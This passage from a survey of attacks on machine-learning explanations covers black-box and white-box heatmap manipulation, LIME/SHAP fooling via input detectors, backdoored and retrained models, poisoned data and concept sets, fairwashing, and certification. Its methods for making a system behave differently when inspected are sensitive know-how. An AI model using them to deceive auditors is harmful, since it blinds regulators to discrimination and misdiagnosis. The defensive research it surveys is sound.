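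They also concluded that the gradient map is the least robust of the five explainers and Guided Backpropagation the most robust, although on Inception-v3 both were among the easiest to manipulate. Rieger and Hansen's white-box attack had a similar task, but it moved the gradient map less towards the target than it moved Guided Backpropagation or LRP, as measured by correlation. The disagreement may come from the measures used rather than from what the two attackers knew. Squared error depends on how each explainer spreads relevance over the image, while correlation ignores the overall scale, so the two measures can rank the same maps differently.

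### How much the map gives away

AttaXAI's attacker doesn't need to know the weights, the architecture or the name of the explainer, so "black-box" covers both the model and the explainer. But the attacker gets very detailed feedback. When the explainer is the plain gradient map, one query returns the derivatives of the model's score, which would take 150,529 queries to obtain by finite differences. A map with one value per pixel, however, merges the derivatives for the three colours. Changing the map is still difficult, because the attacker also has to learn how the map responds to changes in the image, which is what AttaXAI uses its queries for. Tamam and colleagues list a "fully black-box" attack, which would use no feedback from the model, as future work.

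Research on model extraction gives some idea of how much a map helps an attacker, other things being equal. Oksuz and colleagues single out a study by Yan and colleagues as a relatively clean comparison between attackers who copy a model from its predictions alone and attackers who also use its explanations. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 9.25 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These figures can't be applied to AttaXAI, because copying a model is a different task from misleading a doctor. AttaXAI also needs the map to calculate its loss, whereas model extraction can work from predictions alone.

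The service also has to return the map as numbers. If it shows only a coloured overlay on the X-ray, an attacker could recover the relevance values only roughly, and a small step that changes the underlying map might not change the colours.

### Attacks that never see the map

In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023), Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues gave their attacker the model's scores but no access to the explainer. The attacker tried to make the model predict any wrong class while keeping the explanation map close to the original, which is the opposite of AttaXAI's goal.

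The attacker first uses full access to a surrogate classifier to prepare several altered images that fool the surrogate and keep its map nearly unchanged. A genetic algorithm then combines these images, makes small random changes, and submits the results to the real model until the model misclassifies one.

The experiments used CAM as the explainer and two models, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, each serving as the surrogate for the other. They used one ImageNet photograph from each of 1,000 categories, and the target model had classified all of them correctly with more than 60% confidence.

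| Surrogate | Target | Wrong class reached | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-169 | 99% | 210 |
| DenseNet-169 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 189 |

These success rates cover only the prediction, and a map did not have to pass any test for an attack to count as successful. Abdukhamidov and colleagues assessed the maps separately, by looking at examples and measuring how much the highlighted areas overlapped, and found the original and altered maps hard to tell apart.

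*Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm in more detail under the name QuScore. It extends the tests to four models, two explainers (CAM and the gradient map) and the CIFAR images, and reports success rates of 95% to 100% with about 150 queries on average. Simple defences such as JPEG compression left the success rate between 81% and 100%. Altered images also fooled other models 69% of the time on average.

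QuScore's algorithm ranks candidate images by how badly the real model misclassifies them, and it stops as soon as the predicted class is wrong. It does not use the real explainer for either decision. The real explainer's map stays similar only because the surrogate's map did, and because the algorithm deliberately mixes stronger candidates with weaker ones instead of always choosing the strongest. If the real map changes during the second stage, the attacker cannot detect it.

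Both papers claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the target model or its explainer. But in the experiments with CAM, the attacker also used CAM to prepare the images on the surrogate. CAM has few settings to guess, so the attacker effectively knew the explainer and lacked only the model weights it uses. The surrogate was trained on the same ImageNet data as the target, which gave the attacker partial knowledge of the model. On the grid, this is a grey-box attacker with a partly known model and a known explainer. Since images prepared against one explainer often disturb another explainer's map, a hospital that used something other than CAM might get much more revealing heatmaps.

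The same group uses "black-box" in yet another way in *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023). The attacker has the target model label a set of images, trains a student model on those labels, and uses the student as the surrogate. The attacker therefore needs to know less about the classifier in advance. The definition of the black-box setting covers only the classifier and doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the explainer.

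### eXIAA: one step, many queries

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) again assumes an attacker who sees both the scores and the explanations. The attack, eXIAA, keeps the predicted class but changes the explanation map in any direction. It takes the class with the second-highest score, finds an image the model confidently places in that class, and blends a little of it into the original at the points the explainer marks as most important. If the model scores a picture highest for dog and second-highest for cat, the altered picture contains faint traces of a cat.

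Pesce and colleagues call this a one-step attack because the attacker alters the image only once, but it takes more than one query. To find the image that the model classifies most confidently, the attacker has to submit every candidate, so a pool of 50 candidates would mean 51 queries including the original. Collecting that pool is easy for everyday objects but harder for X-rays. "Black-box" again applies to both the model and the explainer, because the attacker can't see the model's weights or architecture and gets the explainer's output without having to know how it works.

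Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with random noise on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the transformer-based ViT-B16, using photographs from 500 ImageNet classes. The table shows how much the maps changed at one of the weaker settings, as a percentage of the total relevance in the original map. The change can exceed 100% because a map can lose old relevance and also gain new relevance elsewhere.

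| Explainer | ResNet-18: eXIAA | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B16: eXIAA | ViT-B16: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 61.3% | 52.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 57.5% | 54.2% | 62.4% | 25.1% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 109.3% | 56.3% |

The model's confidence in its prediction changed by only about 2 percentage points on average. On ViT-B16, the attack changed the maps roughly twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, it changed them by 3 to 9 points more than noise did. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the noise baseline, but their tables show that noise changed the map more for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18 when the attacker altered only the top 1% of features. People would also find the alteration hardest to see at that setting.

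Pesce and colleagues measured visibility with SSIM, a formula that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. The attack altered the images slightly more than noise did by this measure, which may explain part of its advantage. They say the human eye can't detect the alteration, but they didn't test this on people, and they acknowledge that what is visible varies from person to person. They also didn't test whether the new maps look believable, and a doctor might find such a map odd.

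### Assumptions behind low query counts

The attacks by Abdukhamidov and colleagues need a few hundred queries, while AttaXAI may need tens of thousands. These counts aren't a fair comparison of efficiency, because the attacks have different goals and those by Abdukhamidov and colleagues start with a surrogate that AttaXAI's attacker doesn't have.

Suya and colleagues show how much a surrogate can distort such comparisons. An earlier paper compared its attack, ODS-RGF, with the established Square Attack. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average with four surrogate models, while the Square Attack needed 2,317 without any. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried images that fooled the surrogates, and sent queries only for the images that failed to transfer. The average fell to 117 queries, less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's, so the original comparison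 had favoured ODS-RGF largely because only its attacker had surrogates.

Suya and colleagues report that attacks can become much less successful when the surrogate's training data no longer overlaps heavily with the target's. Yet none of the attacks they surveyed assumed an attacker with plenty of data from a different source, which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice. They give the example of an attacker who wants to fool a medical classifier but has only ImageNet photographs. Their survey covers attacks on predictions. Attacks that must also preserve a map probably depend even more on a good surrogate, since two models can agree on their predictions and still have different gradient maps.

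"Black-box" therefore describes quite different attackers in these papers:

| Attack | Feedback per query | What else the attacker has | Goal | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttaXAI | Scores and map | A target image | Same class, chosen map | Hidden model, hidden explainer |
| Query-efficient attack and QuScore | Scores | A surrogate trained on the same data, and the same explainer | Any wrong class, same map | Partly known model, known explainer |
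| eXIAA | Scores and map | A pool of images from the second-likeliest class | Same class, any different map | Hidden model, hidden explainer |

AttaXAI and eXIAA also cannot be ranked by success, because their goals differ. AttaXAI succeeds when the resulting map is close to a chosen map, while eXIAA succeeds when it is far from the original map.

The most closely matched white-box and "black-box" results come from ADV² and the query-efficient attack. Both used ResNet-50, DenseNet-169, CAM and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and both tried to keep the map unchanged. ADV² reached a wrong class in 100% of cases, and the query-efficient attack in 99% to 100%. But ADV² had to reach one particular wrong class, chosen at random from 999, while the query-efficient attack could succeed with any of them. Suya and colleagues warn that aiming for a particular class is much harder, and that easy settings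 push success rates so close to 100% that they hide differences between attacks. The near-identical scores therefore can't show that access to the weights made no difference.

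## Attackers who supply the model, the data or the explanation

The vendor that sold the classifier to the hospital knows more about it than the hospital does, unlike an outsider with an upload account, who knows less. The vendor has the weights and the training data, while a regulator who checks the product may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. If the vendor is the attacker, the attacker has white-box access and the overseer has black-box access. The vendor also doesn't need to alter any X-rays, because it can build the attack into the product.

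The vendor may not know which explainer the regulator or the hospital will use. Some attacks by suppliers depend heavily on knowing this, and others hardly at all.

### A model that detects the explainer's questions

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Regulators and customers can run explainers on the classifier before they approve it. LIME and SHAP both query the model with altered versions of a person's record. Many of these look nothing like real records, because the explainer changes each value independently and might produce, for example, a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

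The company can exploit this by training a detector to tell altered records from real ones. The finished system is

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the discriminatory rule and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from $f$, while the explainer mostly gets answers from $\psi$.

The same trick would work at the hospital. Suppose an X-ray shows a cloudy patch of lung and a pen mark. The vendor's rule $f$ returns 1, for pneumonia, whenever there is a pen mark, and $\psi$ returns 1 whenever a cloudy patch is visible. An explainer that hides one part of the image at a time would get these answers:

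| | $f$ alone | $f$ and $\psi$ combined |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1 | 1 |
| Lung patch hidden | 1 | 0 |
| Pen mark hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Map (lung patch, pen mark) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The combined system still diagnoses every patient by the pen mark, but the map assigns all the relevance to the lung. The explainer that hides features is the easier one to fool here, because the grey areas trigger the detector, although it was the harder one in the earlier two-input example, where the attacker altered a single X-ray. A gradient map uses changes far too small to trigger the detector, so this trick would probably not work on it.

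The company needs to know roughly how the explainer alters its inputs. Slack and colleagues imitated LIME by adding random noise to every value in a record, and SHAP by replacing some values with typical ones. They used data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS dataset), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case.

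A regulator could detect rules this crude without an explainer. The system has to discriminate on real records to serve its purpose, so a regulator who submitted the real COMPAS records and counted the answers by race would find that the model rated all African American defendants, and only them, high-risk. The attack is more worrying when a model mixes race with legitimate features, because a difference between groups could then have several causes, and the regulator would want an explanation to separate them.

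Baniecki and Biecek mention focused sampling of data as one defence against attacks on explanations. If an explainer's queries resembled real records more closely, the company's detector would make more mistakes. Researchers are still working on this attack. *SHLIME* (2025) tries to foil it for both explainers, again using the COMPAS data.

### Retrained weights

A vendor can also change the weights so that the model's explanations are misleading on every input. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took ordinary image classifiers and trained them further with the loss

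$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

The first term keeps the predictions accurate, and the second falls as the explanations get closer to what the attacker wants. To calculate the second term, the attacker has to know the explainer's formula and how the explanation depends on the weights.

The loss can push both terms down together because many sets of weights give the same answers on realistic inputs. Suppose that in a lender's records a feature $x_1$, such as part-time work, always has the same value as the applicant's sex, $x_2$. The score

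$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1 - w)\,x_1 + w\,x_2$$

is then the same for every applicant whatever $w$ is, but the gradient map is $(1-w, w)$. With $w = 1$ all the relevance falls on sex, and with $w = 0$ all of it falls on part-time work. The lender can switch from one to the other without changing a single decision. Both maps describe their model's formula correctly, and women are exactly as well or badly off as before.

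Real features rarely match so perfectly, but a deep network has far more weights to adjust. Heo and colleagues retrained a model on census income data so that LRP no longer assigned much relevance to race and sex, with essentially no loss of accuracy.

The main experiments attacked LRP and GradCAM on three ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121). One version of the attack made the explanation maps highlight the frame of every picture. Another swapped the maps for two classes, so that the map for "elephant" highlighted a fire engine in the same image. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 2% and top-5 accuracy by about 1%. The misleading maps appeared across the whole validation set, whereas an attacker who alters images usually has to prepare each one separately.

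The vendor may not need to guess correctly which explainer will be used. Heo and colleagues found that a model retrained to fool LRP also produced misleading GradCAM and gradient maps. Images altered to fool one explainer often fail to fool others. This is probably because retraining changes the weights and activations that all three explainers use, while an altered image exploits only how one explainer responds to one input.

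The evidence for transfer is limited, though. All three explainers rely on the model's internals, so the results don't show that the retrained model would fool LIME. Heo and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if a similarity score fell within a range they had chosen for each type of attack.

They point out that a regulator usually has no original model to compare with the manipulated one. But a hospital that gets an "update" to a classifier it already uses can run both versions on old X-rays and compare the heatmaps as well as the predictions.

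### A trigger that switches the explanation

A vendor who expects the regulator to inspect some heatmaps might want them to be correct most of the time. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) built models whose explanations mislead only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small square in one corner. They retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.9% accuracy for prediction-preserving, dual and explanation-preserving attacks. They call the dual attack a red herring because the explanation draws attention to something irrelevant, and the explanation-preserving attack full disguise because the heatmap looks as if there were no trigger.

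The table gives the results for full disguise. The last two columns contain the average squared difference from the original model's map, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Explainer | Accuracy without trigger | Attacker's class reached with trigger | Map difference without trigger | Map difference with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 91.5% | 99.9% | 0.381 | 0.613 |
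| GradCAM | 91.2% | 100% | 0.077 | 0.115 |
| Propagation-based map | 90.9% | 99.8% | 0.076 | 0.133 |

An acceptance test that measured only accuracy would probably miss a loss of one percentage point or less. The attack is weakest on gradient maps, which differ noticeably from the originals even without the trigger, although Noppel and colleagues judged that they still looked very similar.

Full disguise also defeated SentiNet, a defence that relies on explanations. SentiNet uses GradCAM to find the part of an image that drives the prediction, then pastes that part onto other images to see whether it changes their predictions too. A classifier based on these measurements separated triggered images from clean ones at least 97% of the time against an ordinary trigger attack, but at most 66.4% of the time against full disguise, where guessing would give 50%.

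Noppel and colleagues tested the red herring attack on a malware detector, using 129,728 Android apps. When the malware carried a trigger made of rare web addresses, the detector classified all of it as harmless. The ten features ranked most important in the explanations had a 99.9% overlap with the ten harmless features the attacker had chosen. Without the trigger, the explanations had an 88.3% overlap with the original ones. The share of the detector's alarms that were correct fell from 65.9% to 57.4%, so a customer who kept records might notice the extra false alarms.

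This kind of attack requires more exact knowledge of the explainer than Heo and colleagues' results suggest. In Noppel and colleagues' tests, an attack on one explainer did not reliably work on another, though there was a mild tendency for attacks to carry over between GradCAM and the propagation-based method. The results may differ because the attacks have different goals. A frame around every picture is a crude change that could easily carry over to several explainers, while a triggered model has to produce one map with the trigger and another without it. As a defence, Noppel and colleagues suggest checking whether several explainers agree. They also observed that their attack changed the model's weights more than an ordinary trigger attack does, which might help a customer who can inspect the weights.

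The person who uses the trigger need not have the model's weights or know which explainer is in use. If someone at the vendor had prepared the model, a clinic insider could simply put a sticker on the film. A threat model with a single attacker would have to classify the two together as white-box, even though the insider knows only what the sticker looks like.

Baniecki and Biecek describe a reversed variation by Viering and colleagues, in which the manipulated network gives false GradCAM maps by default and a particular pattern in the input restores the original maps.

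### Poisoned training data

A hospital that trains its own classifier may still buy or download the images. In Zhang, Gao and Su (2021), *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data. The aim is to change the explanation for one particular input, such as a certain patient's X-ray, while its predicted class stays the same. In simplified form, the attacker looks for a set of poisoned examples $P$ that solves

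$$\min_P \; \lVert g(x; \theta_P) - m \rVert^2 \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_P = \arg\min_\theta L(D \cup P;\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the chosen input, $m$ is the map the attacker wants, $g$ is the explainer, $D$ is the clean training data and $\theta_P$ is the weights that result from training on $D$ and $P$. Other terms keep the prediction correct and the poisoned examples close to the chosen input. The attacker controls only $P$, so they can affect the map only through the hospital's own training.

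The paper calls its attacker white-box, with access to the architecture and parameters of both the model and the explainer. But the final weights don't exist when the attacker prepares the data, and they depend partly on the model's random initialisation. Zhang, Gao and Su therefore prepared the examples on several surrogate models at once, each initialised differently. A real data supplier would know the explainer and the architecture but only approximately the weights, which is grey-box on the grid.

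They tested the attack on photographs of 120 dog breeds and on the medical records of 9,703 older women, with ten chosen inputs from each. The table shows how much the highlighted features overlap with those the attacker wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison method blends existing training examples with the chosen input.

| Data and explainer | Blending | Poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|
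| Dogs, gradient map | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dogs, CAM | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Medical records, gradient map | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Medical records, CAM | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The attack beats blending in every comparison, but none of its results reaches the overlap of 0.5 that the ADV² experiments used as a threshold for a plausible map. The table also omits the overlap before any attack, so it's unclear how far the explanations moved. The method also needs many poisoned examples to influence the explanation of one picture. They typically made up less than 10% of the training set, but for the dogs 10% is about 1,850 photographs. On these figures, a data supplier has much less control over an explanation than the vendor of a finished model.

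### Altered concept examples

Some explainers need a collection of data of their own, and it can be far smaller than the training set. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class such as "zebra". The user supplies a few dozen pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier then finds the direction $v$ in the model's activations that separates the two groups. For an image with activations $a$, the score is

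$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

where $h$ is the part of the model that turns those activations into a score for "zebra". A positive $S$ means that making the activations more "striped" raises the zebra score.

Someone who controls the pictures of stripes therefore controls $v$. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) made changes to such pictures that are hard to see. Before the attack, the average score of "striped" for zebras was between 0.66 and 0.90 in four layers of an ImageNet classifier. Afterwards it was between 0.17 and 0.44, depending on the layer and the version of the attack. In the example behind the title, altered pictures of corgis made "corgi" look like an important concept for recognising honeycombs.

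Random noise also lowered the scores, to between 0.61 and 0.67. In one layer the score fell from 0.90 to 0.62, so an attacker needs no knowledge to do part of the damage there. Brown and Kvinge conclude that explainers of this kind are brittle even without an attacker.

The attacker needs to read and replace the example pictures, and needs either the model or a surrogate. Pictures altered using one network also lowered the scores in two networks with different designs, except at one layer of one of them. The attacker does not need to know the exact explainer, as long as that explainer finds its concepts with a linear classifier. The same altered pictures also disrupted a second explainer, which draws an image of what activates a neuron most strongly. They changed its images about five times as much as swapping one set of clean examples for another did.

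At the hospital, an attacker would do this by tampering with a shared folder of X-rays that illustrate "cloudy patch". Colleagues tend to reuse such a folder, so one alteration could affect every later explanation that involves the concept, whereas altering a patient's X-ray affects only the explanation for that X-ray.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

Whoever supplies the explanation can mislead a reader without changing the model or the data. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou) gives the example of a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan. The bank can switch to another type of explainer, change the settings of the one it uses, or rerun a randomised explainer until it gets an explanation it likes. Each explanation is technically correct, but the customer sees only the one that suits the bank.

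The third option needs very little skill. Suppose that one LIME run in ten happens to leave gender out of the top features. If the runs are independent, a bank that repeats the explanation 20 times will get at least one such result with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The bank can also choose from many explanations of the same decision. Goethals and colleagues ran ten algorithms that produce counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the applicant to get the loan. For one rejected applicant, nine of the algorithms found an explanation, and these varied so widely that the bank could include any feature by choosing the right algorithm. One algorithm, DiCE, lets the user list the features that may appear. If the bank leaves demographic features off the list, the explanation cannot reveal discrimination.

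Goethals and colleagues credit Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) with the idea of fairwashing a model by selecting explanations. The attacker must be able to run at least one explainer, but doesn't need the model's weights if the explainer is query-based. A consultant who writes reports about someone else's model could carry out this attack.

### Law students and a biased bail model

Misleading explanations matter only if people believe them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people do, using 47 law students who all had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should and should not use. They most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

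Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite of what the students wanted, using race and gender and ignoring both desired features. They wrote three explanations for it, each a short set of if-then rules that nearly always gave the same answer as the model. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, picked at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

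| What the student saw | Race and gender | Desired features | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with desired features only | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

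Leaving out race and gender changed most students' answers, even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. With about ten people in each group, chance is an unlikely cause of such a large gap. Lakkaraju and Bastani think the desired features probably increased trust further, but the difference between 70% and 88% is only about two people, too few to show it. The study also asked students about a hypothetical deployment, and a judge with a real case might look more closely.

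The study is nevertheless direct evidence that a misleading explanation can change what people accept, which most experiments on attacks don't measure. Lakkaraju and Bastani constructed the explanations from the model's answers without using its internal rules, so a black-box attacker could have done the same. The explanations were persuasive because a survey had shown what the audience expected, which is the knowledge that $K_H$ stands for in a threat model.

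High agreement with the model offers little protection, as the lender's example shows. If part-time work and sex always match, the rule "refuse part-time workers" agrees perfectly with a model that refuses women. Lakkaraju and Bastani extended this to imperfect matches. Let $L$ be the share of cases in which two rules disagree, $B$ the model, $E$ its best explanation, and $E_+$ an explanation that avoids the forbidden features. Then

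$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is how often the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with $B$, and $\epsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement from explaining that substitute model with acceptable features only. If the three quantities are 1%, 2% and 1%, the attacker can offer an explanation that never mentions race or gender and still agrees with the model in at least 94% of cases.

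Six more students could explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treats people of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This result is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that interactive explanations solve the problem.

### Opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues (2022) concluded that explanations added after the fact fail to achieve their purpose when the provider and the reader have opposed interests. According to Goethals and colleagues, the argument starts from the premise that a model's decision generally has no single true internal reason. For example, there is no mathematically unique way to say how much each feature contributed. Every explainer must therefore make assumptions, and different explainers, settings and reference data give different explanations. A provider whose interests conflict with the reader's will pick the explanation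 that suits it best. Data scientists who debug their own company's model don't face this problem, because nobody gains from choosing a misleading explanation.

The premise about true reasons is convincing for questions like "how much did sex matter?", because every value of $w$ in the lender's example fits the same decisions. But other questions about a model have a definite answer. A reader who can query the model can find out whether this applicant would have got the loan as a man by changing one entry and running the model again. This check can expose some false explanations, but it can fail on a system like Slack and colleagues', which may detect that the altered record is artificial.

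A regulator could stop a bank from choosing whichever explanation suits it by prescribing the explainer, its settings and even its random numbers. However, a vendor who knows the prescribed explainer in advance can train the model to fool it, as Heo and colleagues did with LRP. It would be safer for the regulator to choose the explainer only after the vendor has handed over the model, as with the hospital's random choice.

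Another response is to give the reader several explanations. Goethals and colleagues cite work by Bove and colleagues, who argue that loan applicants can benefit from this. Providing several explanations would make selective reporting harder, but only if someone other than the bank chooses them.

A provider could also use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Goethals and colleagues see no manipulation problem with such models at present, though they would like researchers to check. The bail study gives this view some support, since nearly all the students who saw the model's own rules rejected the model. This approach would help with bail and credit decisions, where a short list of rules can be enough, but a chest X-ray classifier has no such list.

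## What a test against one kind of attacker shows about the others

A hospital that commissions a security test of its heatmaps cannot test them against every possible attacker. Whether it gives the tester an upload account or the model's weights, it will want to know what the result shows about the attackers the test did not cover.

### More knowledge never weakens the best attack

An attacker who knows more can ignore the surplus. If an outsider with an upload account can make the heatmap highlight the letter in the corner of the film, a former employee of the vendor who has the weights and the heatmap code can follow the same steps. Let $s^*(K)$ be the success rate of the best attack that anyone could carry out with knowledge $K$. Then

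$$K \subseteq K' \;\Longrightarrow\; s^*(K) \le s^*(K')$$

In Noppel and Wressnegger's threat-model formula, the attacker picks the best result they can produce from their knowledge, $K$. Extra knowledge adds options without removing any, so the same conclusion follows.

If an attacker with little knowledge succeeds, any attacker who knows at least as much can succeed too. A heatmap that withstood the best possible white-box attack would also withstand every grey-box and black-box attack with the same goal.

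A successful attack by someone with the weights and the explainer does not show that an outsider who can only send queries could do the same, and an outsider's failure does not show that the system is safe. Suppose a vendor has hidden a trigger in the model made of 20 pixels, each black or white, and only one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ patterns makes the heatmap misleading. Someone with the weights and the explainer can try every pattern on their own computer. An outsider limited to 50,000 queries, the limit in AttaXAI, has less than a 5% chance of finding the right one.

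The argument also requires that $K'$ contains everything in $K$, including what the attacker sees. AttaXAI needs a heatmap for every query. A white-box attacker can compute those heatmaps, so AttaXAI's success shows that a white-box attacker could succeed too. A technician who has the weights but doesn't know the explainer and never sees a heatmap can't copy the attack, so AttaXAI's success doesn't show whether the technician could succeed. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's ordering also doesn't rank an attacker who knows only the model against one who knows only the explainer.

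### Why measured results can break the order

The ordering applies to the best possible attack, but an experiment measures a particular attack $a$, and all it establishes is

$$s(a) \le s^*(K)$$

A high success rate proves that the system is vulnerable, but a low one may only mean that the tester used a poor attack. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, say of their own experiments that an attack shows one bad input and cannot rule out a worse one.

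A black-box attack can therefore do better in a test than a white-box attack on the same system. On a ReLU network, for example, an attacker who differentiates the gradient map directly gets no useful direction, while one who tries random changes can see the map move. The white-box attacker does worse here only because they used the weights badly.

### Gradient masking

Some defences cause this failure through gradient masking, which means blocking the attacker's calculation without removing the weakness. In the two-input model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(300\,x_2)$, suppose the hospital rounds each input to the nearest 0.001 and draws the gradient map at the rounded values. A very small change to the letter $x_2$ then usually has no effect, so the derivative that a white-box attacker relies on is zero almost everywhere and the attack never leaves its starting point.

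| | Start | After a step of 0.001 | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter $x_2$ | 0.00524 | 0.00624 | 0.01047 |
| Rounded value | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Gradient map | (1, 0.21) | (1, 0.68) | (1, 2.97) |

An outsider who tries a step of 0.001 sees the letter's relevance rise from 0.21 to 0.68 and knows to continue. At the attacker's goal, the letter has almost three times the relevance of the lung patch, about as much as without the defence. A white-box attacker who notices the rounding can find the right direction on the model without rounding, then check the result on the real model.

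Tests against one kind of attack misled researchers who were defending models' predictions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting altered images by designing attacks that took each detector into account. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The paper lists warning signs of masked gradients, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, or random search that succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails.

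A fair test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows the defence and tries to get around it, as Zhang and colleagues did with feature squeezing. Some defences for explanations have not faced such a test. Noppel describes a 2024 defence against manipulated models, in which the customer replaces the layers that normalise activations across a batch of inputs. It is not yet known whether this works against a vendor who expects it.

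If an adaptive attack fails, that is better evidence of robustness than the failure of a standard attack, but someone may still find a better attack.

### A guarantee that does not depend on knowledge

A hospital could avoid this problem by proving that no small change to the X-ray can move the heatmap far. Noppel and Wressnegger define several versions of this requirement. The one that fits prediction-preserving attacks says that for every image $\tilde{x}$,

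$$d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \delta \;\wedge\; F(\tilde{x}) = F(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists \gamma > 0:\; d_E\big(h(x),\, \gamma\, h(\tilde{x})\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original X-ray, $F$ is the predicted class and $h$ is the explanation. In words, if an altered X-ray is within distance $\delta$ of the original and gets the same diagnosis, its heatmap differs from the original's by at most $\epsilon$. The factor $\gamma$ allows for rescaling, since display software usually stretches heatmap values to a fixed range.

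The proven statement covers every image within $\delta$ of the original, however the attacker found it. If it holds for a patient's X-ray, it still holds after someone leaks the model's weights, the explainer's settings and the proof itself.

For the two-input model, suppose $d$ and $d_E$ measure the largest change in any single entry, and the explainer sets each input to zero in turn. It gives the lung patch a relevance equal to its brightness and the letter a relevance of at most 0.01. If neither input changes by more than $\delta = 0.01$, neither relevance can change by more than 0.01, so the guarantee holds with $\epsilon = 0.01$.

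The gradient map does much worse. Noppel and Wressnegger prove that if an explanation never moves more than $K$ times as far as the input, the requirement holds with $\epsilon = K\delta$. In this model the gradient changes at a rate of up to 900, so their result guarantees $\epsilon = 0.01$ only for $\delta \approx 0.000011$, which is 1/900 of $\epsilon$. Real networks can be worse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises constructions for typical inputs to ReLU networks in which a small change barely affects the prediction but moves the gradient map as far as the attacker likes.

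The guarantee assumes that the model and the explainer are fixed, so it doesn't cover a vendor who retrains the model, replaces the explainer or chooses which explanation to show. A manipulated model can fully satisfy the guarantee. For example, if the heatmap highlights the frame of every X-ray, no change to the image will move the heatmap. The guarantee therefore shows that an explanation is stable, but not that it is faithful.

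The guarantee also leaves out attackers who change the diagnosis, because it compares only images with the same predicted class. Dropping that condition would cover dual attacks, but Noppel and Wressnegger point out that it would help the explanation-preserving attacker. The clinic insider who fakes a case of pneumonia wants the heatmap to stay the same, which the guarantee would then ensure. The hospital could instead require the heatmap to change noticeably whenever the diagnosis changes, but that would help a dual attacker who will accept any different heatmap. A hospital may therefore have to decide which of these attackers worries it most.

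### Certificates for heatmaps

A certificate proves that such a guarantee holds for a particular input. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), certification in research on predictions replaces testing with a formal implication: if a point has a certificate, the prediction stays the same throughout a specified set of changes.

The linear regions of a ReLU network hinder attacks on plain gradient maps, and they also let the defender certify that a map is stable. The hospital can calculate the largest ball around the X-ray that fits inside the X-ray's linear region, and every image in that ball has the same gradient map. This proof works only for the gradient and can't cover images outside the region.

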